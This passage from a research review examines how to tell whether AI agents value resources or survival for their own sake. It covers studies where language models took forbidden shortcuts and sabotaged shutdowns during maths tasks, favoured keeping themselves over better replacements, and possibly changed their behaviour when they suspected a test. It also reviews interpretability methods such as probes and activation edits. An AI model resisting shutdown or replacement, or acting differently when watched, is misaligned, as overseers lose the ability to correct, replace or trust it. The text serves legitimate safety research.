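The comparison also provides little evidence about models that never took the shortcuts. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Even when the shortcut was allowed and useful, the models took it in only 8% of runs. A model could also have a terminal value for resources that was too weak to justify the extra steps a useless shortcut requires.

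Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37. Like locking the door, it made the shortcut the only way to finish. Calling success critical made no difference, which is consistent with an instrumental explanation because the official procedure still worked. As in the slope-and-intercept test, higher stakes make a means worth more only if the agent may need it. To find out whether the number of shortcuts rises with the stakes, the researchers would need to raise the stakes while the official procedure was blocked.

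The records of the runs mostly support an instrumental explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited the 86 cases and judged that in 83 the model took a shortcut aimed at completing the task. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 78 it linked the shortcut to the task in its own messages. Such messages are weak evidence of what caused the behavior, so the researchers base their main results on what the models did and make no claim about the models' underlying goals.

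The researchers also looked for signs that models had recognized the test. They found clear remarks to that effect in 11 of the 1,680 runs, and the model took the shortcut in only one of those. The real number could be higher, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. If suspicion makes models behave better, it would lower all the shortcut counts. It could also distort the comparison between the two allowed shortcuts, because a useless shortcut that the rules expressly permit may look more like a trap than a useful one.

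### Resisting shutdown

Staying in operation is the standard example of a convergent instrumental goal. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown while solving simple maths problems. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a follow-up analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda indicated that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behavior. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they could not do both. In the follow-up tests, the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, and also when the shutdown order came after the models had finished the problems.

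Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, a model that wants to keep running only to finish its task has no reason to resist shutdown once the task is done. The models' compliance at that point is therefore evidence against a strong terminal value of staying on, and against a cached habit of resisting shutdowns in general. It does not show whether they resisted earlier because they reasoned about how to finish the task or because they misunderstood what the user wanted.

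A weaker terminal value could still be there. Suppose a model values staying in operation at 2 points and following a clear instruction at 10. It shuts down whenever the instruction is clear, just as a planner with b = 2 leaves a key behind if fetching it would lose 10 points. When instructions conflict, following one means disobeying the other, so even a small value could decide which one the model follows. Telling the model to shut down after the task is a better test, but the model still has an order to obey. A researcher looking for small values would need to give the model a free choice between stopping and continuing when it has nothing left to do.

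Some people also object that clearer instructions do not remove the larger danger. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task is doing what the argument about convergent instrumental goals predicts, and it could have the same reason to resist in every new task that a shutdown would interrupt. A rule about shutdowns does not cover the other harmful actions that might help it finish. On this view, it makes little difference whether the value is terminal, because a capable agent could work out in each task that staying in operation is useful.

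The reply is that the difference affects what people can do about it. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, people can tell it that certain constraints come first. A terminal value carried from one task to the next would not depend on those instructions. The two sides disagree mainly about how reliably instructions will control more capable models, which the experiments on maths problems cannot show.

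If a model recognizes the test, its behavior could distort these results in either direction. A model that finds a sudden shutdown notice amid easy problems may treat finishing despite the notice as the real puzzle, and resist shutdown for that reason. A model that suspects a safety test may comply in order to pass. Neither response would show how much the model values staying in operation.

### Judging one's own replacement

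In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preservation without ordering models to shut down. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which an organization could replace an AI system with one that scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every scenario once as the system already in use and once as its proposed replacement, with both systems' scores unchanged.

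The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, but recommends the new system when it plays the new one. A model that answered at random would show this pattern in 25% of scenarios and the opposite pattern in another 25%. The opposite pattern was extremely rare, so random answers do not explain the results. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that does not reason before answering.

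A different belief about the scores cannot explain why a model's recommendation changed with its role. Caution about switching systems can't fully explain it either, because switching has the same drawbacks in both roles. The researchers also asked the models to compare the two systems as an outside judge. When the scores were close, GPT-OSS-20B mostly advised keeping the old system, both as the judge and when playing the old system. When the scores were further apart, it favored the replacement as the judge but was more reluctant to do so when playing the old system. Caution may therefore explain some of the reluctance when the scores were close, but not the change between roles.

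It is less clear that the models valued their own survival. Each model's instructions specified which system it was, so it may have been arguing for the side it had been given. A language model asked to represent one of two brands of database might make the same switch, even though its survival would not be at stake. The neutral role removes both the model's stake in the outcome and its assigned side, so it does not separate these explanations. A better control would give the model a product to represent but no stake in whether the customer chose it.

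The researchers also changed the description of the replacement in tests on two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering. When the instructions described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, the rate fell from 77% to 68% in the ordinary version and from 33% to 17% in the reasoning version. An agent that valued the survival of something like itself might respond this way. But an organization would also find it easier to switch to a closely related system, which gives the model an instrumental reason to accept the replacement.

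Migliarini and colleagues also told the two versions that they were being evaluated. The rate rose by 2 percentage points in the ordinary version and fell by 13.5 points in the reasoning version. The fall could mean that the reasoning version hides its preference when told it is being tested. But without being told this, its rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so the fall could also be noise. More reasoning lowered the rate in GPT-OSS-20B too, from 70% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. The model may have compared the scores more carefully or worked out what the test was for.

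Even a low rate does not show that a model weighs the evidence impartially. In another experiment, Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results and addressed the models by their own names. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest rate in the main test, agreed to be replaced in 51% to 100% of trials, depending on the challenger, even though some challengers had lower scores. The researchers suggest that the model's low rate may partly reflect too much deference.

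The main test varies the model's role but not whether staying in operation would be useful. The researchers could vary this too by stating in half the scenarios that the old system is partway through a job only it can finish, and in the other half that all its work is done. If a model resisted replacement only when it had a job to finish, it would be treating its survival as a means. If it resisted equally often in both cases, the instrumental explanation would become less likely, but the model might still be playing its assigned role.

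## Can the difference be found inside the agent?

The tests on language models left several explanations open, such as a mistaken belief about the key or a model playing its assigned role. A researcher with access to an agent's network can try to choose between them by tracing what produces the behavior.

Suppose the network contains a *representation* of the door, a pattern of internal activity that differs between locked and open doors. In the plain planner, the tendency to seek the key comes entirely from this pattern and whatever represents the 10 points behind the door. In the bonus planner, part of that tendency remains even when the pattern represents an open door.

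### Editing the door

To test for this, the researcher leaves the real door locked, changes the pattern inside the agent from "locked" to "open", and measures how much the agent will now give up for the key.

| Agent at a locked door | Most it will give up for the key | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain planner | 10 | 0 |
| Bonus planner with b = 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Cached agent | about 10 | about 10 |

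The value a prudent planner puts on the key falls only to what it expects the key to be worth at later doors. The edit can also reveal mixtures of instrumental and terminal value. Two agents in the section on training estimated a key's value at 10 points, but the locked door accounted for 5 of those points in one and 9.4 in the other. Editing the door would remove exactly those points.

For these agents, actually opening the door would give the same results as the edit. The edit is more useful when an agent's beliefs do not respond to evidence. For example, a planner that always treats the door as locked and the room as holding 10 points makes the same choices as a planner with b = 10 that knows the door is open. The edit bypasses the process that forms beliefs, so the first planner's price drops to 0 while the second's stays at 10.

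The representation is also hardest to find in this case. Researchers usually look for activity that differs between locked and open doors, but in this planner nothing differs. The same problem arises if an agent has only met locked doors, because its network may never have learned to represent them as locked.

If the edit changes nothing, the agent may have a terminal bonus or a cached value, since neither depends on the door. But the edit may also have failed. The network could hold a second copy of the information, or the pattern could be a by-product that the agent never uses. The researcher needs a sign that the edit worked, such as the agent walking up to the locked door as if it could pass. If the agent shows such a sign and still fetches the key, its attraction to the key doesn't depend on the door.

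Some internal differences have no effect on behavior. An inspector could tell Wiewiora's two learners apart by their stored numbers, even though both learners behave the same way.

### Reading a model's map of the maze

The usual tool for finding a representation is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the agent's situation from its network's activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which describes offering a language model a useless key, also describes probes of the same model in ordinary mazes. In 11-by-11 mazes, a probe correctly identified the contents of about 76% of squares from the model's activity just before it started reasoning. A simpler, linear probe was correct for 39%. The better probe usually found the goal, but it often marked neighboring squares as the goal too, and it was less reliable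 at identifying walls.

A decoded map could help identify mistaken beliefs. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map, so an inaccurate picture of the maze may explain some of its mistakes. But the model's moves were right slightly more often on the real maze (about 87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%), so the map must contain some errors that the model did not make.

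Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the model's plans. A probe applied after the model had reasoned predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to recover. The same kind of probe, applied before the reasoning, predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7% of the time, though guessing would almost never do so.

Neither result shows that the model used what the probes found. To test this, the researchers used *activation patching*, copying internal activity from one run into another. They took pairs of mazes in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so the correct moves differed. Copying the activity of a single layer, one of the network's successive stages of calculation, never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at the words that describe the maze always changed it,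 but this is much like showing the model the other maze, so it doesn't isolate the representation of the goal. The map probes also had no category for keys or doors, so they couldn't show whether the model represented a use for the key.

### Plans inside Sokoban players

Researchers have had more success with small networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game to plan with. For each square, their probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps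 before moving, these routes became more accurate, as would be expected if it were using the time to plan.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. In 200 puzzles, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added activity that meant "never step here" to squares on the short path, and activity that pointed onto the long path. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. Random patterns of similar strength worked about 30% of the time. In puzzles where the edit had to make the agent push a box the long way round, it worked 56% to 81% of the time.

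So the agent's moves depend on its internal plan, but the edits do not show what makes a step in that plan worth taking. Marking a square as "never" is like deleting "fetch the key" from the plan. To test whether the agent values the key instrumentally, we would have to change the reason for fetching it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced a similar network in enough detail to suggest where to make such a change. Its activity is arranged in channels, each with one number for every square. Some channels mark the targets, and others store planned moves in a particular direction. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. An instrumental value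 should likewise disappear when it no longer leads to the goal.

The channels affect what the agent does. Erasing the contents of the 59 channels that hold plans reduced the rate of solved puzzles by about 58%, compared with about 11% for the other 37 channels. The researchers could also make the agent take a different action of their choice 88% of the time by setting the movement channels directly. The equivalent of the door test would be to erase a target from the channels that mark targets and see whether the agent still pushed a box there.

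A probe that predicts well may still be useless for editing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that most probes of such a network were accurate, but edits made with them had little effect on its actions. Only edits made with the probe for the direction boxes would move had a strong effect.

### Editing goals in larger models

One experiment on a language model comes close to the door test. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of small tasks to program in order, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They studied attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text, and found 122 whose combined output represented the next task. When they copied that output from a run in Python into a run in C++, the model programmed the Python run's task in C++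 in up to 96% of cases.

They then edited the model's record of its own progress. When the model had finished task A and should have done task B next, the researchers copied in part of the activity of a larger set of 250 heads from a run in which both tasks were finished. The model skipped B and started on the task after it in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% when they used random heads. Its pursuit of B therefore depended, at least in part, on an internal representation of whether B still needed doing. The equivalent in the key example would be an agent that leaves the key because an edit has made it treat the door as already open.

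However, these tasks came from the user's instructions, and the model seemed to keep looking them up in the prompt as it wrote instead of carrying a goal forward internally. The same method might not find a value that training had built into the model's parameters.

The experiment also shows how a researcher can miss a dependence. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented the 122 heads from reading the task description, the model did the next task almost as well as before, because other heads supplied the information. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. Someone who stopped at 122 might have concluded that the model did not need the description.

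Whether an edit changes an agent's goal also depends on where in the model it is made. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tried to change the goal of a simulated robot that follows written instructions. Adding a fixed pattern at layer 8, an early layer, made the robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 runs. Fixed patterns and one-time copies at layers 12 to 20 failed in all 158 runs. At layer 24, an edit worked in 15 of 18 runs, but only when the researchers repeated it for every part of each action.

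The probe for the robot's goal gave similar readings whether the robot was told to do a task or not to do it. When told not to do a task, the robot did it anyway in 79% of runs. In the other runs it completed no task, yet the probe's reading still matched the forbidden one. The probe seems to have tracked which task was named in the instruction. Similarly, a probe for "key" could respond to the sight of a key without measuring how much the agent values it.

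In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers could use a model's internal activity to predict how settled it was on its next action, but they could not reliably control that action by editing the activity. They warn against concluding that the activity has no effect, because they tried only some layers and some kinds of edit, and they knew of no edit that did work in that model to compare with.

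### An entropy test for self-preservation

In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Altman (2026) claims to separate terminal from instrumental self-preservation with a method called the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol. He tested it on simple agents in a 10-by-10 grid with a goal and a trap that shuts the agent down. He built one type of agent to maximize the time it stayed alive and another to maximize task reward, which made staying alive valuable only as a means. He labeled the agents by these objectives and recorded 30 runs of each type, with seven features for each of 100 steps, including the agent's position, reward and closeness to the goal.

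Altman then fitted a quantum Boltzmann machine to these records. Despite its name, this statistical model runs on an ordinary computer. His version had eight hidden units. He calculated an entropy from half of them and interprets it as a measure of how tightly the two halves are coupled. He expected a terminal value for survival to produce tighter coupling than an instrumental one. The average entropy was 0.381 higher for the agents that valued survival for its own sake, and he reports that the full protocol classified the agents with 100% accuracy.

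But the hidden units are part of the statistical model, not the agents. The protocol uses only a record of what each agent did and what happened to it, so two agents with identical records would get identical scores, whatever they valued. The method can separate the two types only if they behave differently. They probably did, since an agent that maximizes only its time alive has no reason to go to the goal. The method could not distinguish the plain planner from the bonus planner in training.

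The separation may not require the quantum formula either. Altman also fitted an ordinary Boltzmann machine and calculated how often a survival agent's score was higher than a task agent's. The result was 0, which he counts as a failure. But 0 means the survival agents always scored lower, so reversing the scores would separate the two types perfectly.

It is also doubtful that the entropy measures coupling. The printed formula for the model's energy has no term linking one hidden unit to another, so for any given record the units are independent, and the entropy of the four units is the sum of their separate entropies. That sum is highest when the record has the least influence on the units. With Altman's settings, the maximum is about 2.33, which four units would have with no input. In a second environment, a corridor, the averages for different types of agent were close to this maximum,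 between 2.22 and 2.26. If his code follows the printed formula, a high score means only that the agent's record had little influence on the units.

Altman reports several failures. In the corridor, the difference between the two types was slightly reversed. In another comparison, it shrank from 0.863 on the original grid to 0.0025 on a 50-by-50 grid. Agents that imitated survival-seeking escaped detection 40% to 75% of the time. One result supports the protocol. When he blended the two objectives, average entropy rose fairly steadily with the weight on survival, though the agents' behavior presumably changed with that weight too. A better test would apply the measure to activity inside two types of agent that behave identically.

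### Does every part act for its own sake?

Even if we could see everything inside an agent, we might not be able to tell which of its values are terminal. In gwern's view, a circuit that moves the agent towards keys just acts, as a muscle does, so whether this attraction to keys counts as "intrinsic" depends on the level at which we describe the agent.

Suppose one circuit adds 10 points to the value the agent assigns to any key it sees, and a second subtracts 10 points when the door is open. The first circuit's output is the same whether the door is locked or open, so on its own it looks like a terminal value. But if a researcher edits the agent's representation of the door from "locked" to "open", the second circuit cancels the first, and the agent will no longer give up anything for the key. This shows that the agent as a whole values the key only as a means of opening the door.

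Training could weaken the second circuit, just as it could remove the plain planner's check for a door. The agent would then fetch useless keys even though the first circuit had not changed. This is one way Turner's prediction about reinforced circuits could come true. To predict the agent, a researcher therefore needs to know whether its final choice still depends on the payoff, and can test that without deciding what each circuit is "for".

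gwern's point does still apply to time. The cached agent's pursuit doesn't depend on the payoff within one episode, but it does over many. A researcher has to choose a period, and has to decide whether the agent's learning during that period counts as part of the agent.

### Terminal for the animal, instrumental for evolution

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg treat evolution as a search for reward functions that make animals successful. On this view, a reward that evolution favored because it helped animals reproduce can be terminal for the animal but instrumental for evolution.

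Suppose agents can plan only one step ahead, and a breeder repeatedly copies the ones that earn the most points. An agent at a locked door needs a bonus above 1 to fetch the key, so after some generations they might all have b = 2. If the breeder then leaves every door open, agents with the bonus lose a point on each useless key and agents without it do better, so the bonus gradually disappears from the population. But each agent that has the bonus keeps fetching keys for as long as it exists, even if we edit its representation of the door.

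The population's pursuit of keys depends on the payoff, even though the individual agent's pursuit does not. Training shapes an artificial agent as a breeder shapes a population, so we can't tell how the agent values keys from the fact that a trainer rewarded them only as a means. If training stops before the agent is deployed, nothing will remove its bonus for keys when they become useless.

### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

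Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can read an agent's goals from either its behavior or its internals, partly because a goal can always be described more finely. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat, and it may want it now but not tomorrow. No experiment will rule out every such description. But a researcher doesn't need a complete description to measure how much of the pursuit depends on a particular payoff. If an agent will give up 10 points for a key, editing the door would show how many of those points are due to the door, even if the agent likes all small metal objects and not just keys.

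They also point out that different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, which makes goals hard to find. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from the raw parameters which task each network had learned.

This experiment is weak evidence against causal tests. Two networks can do the same calculation with their hidden units in a different order, which changes the order of their parameters. Giving each network examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which task it had learned. Mechanisms can also be similar across networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of planning channels in four more networks they trained independently. Where the mechanisms differ, a researcher can look for the representation of the door in each agent separately.

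Rajcic and Søgaard's third reason is that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse could learn to find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. An agent might likewise fetch keys only when it sees a red door, because every locked door in training was red. It might have no representation of locks, so a researcher who tried to edit one could wrongly conclude that the agent wanted keys for their own sake. If the researcher painted the door blue, the agent would stop fetching keys, which would show that its pursuit of them still depended on the door. The coding model that kept looking up its task in the prompt is another example, since part of what sustained its goal was text outside the network. A causal test therefore has to change the agent's surroundings as well as its internals.

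Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They propose studying agents in realistic simulations instead. They are right that the result depends partly on the observer. To test whether an agent's pursuit of something depends on its payoffs, the observer has to remove those payoffs, and may not think of them all. But a simulation has the same weakness, because someone has to decide what a key can do in it.
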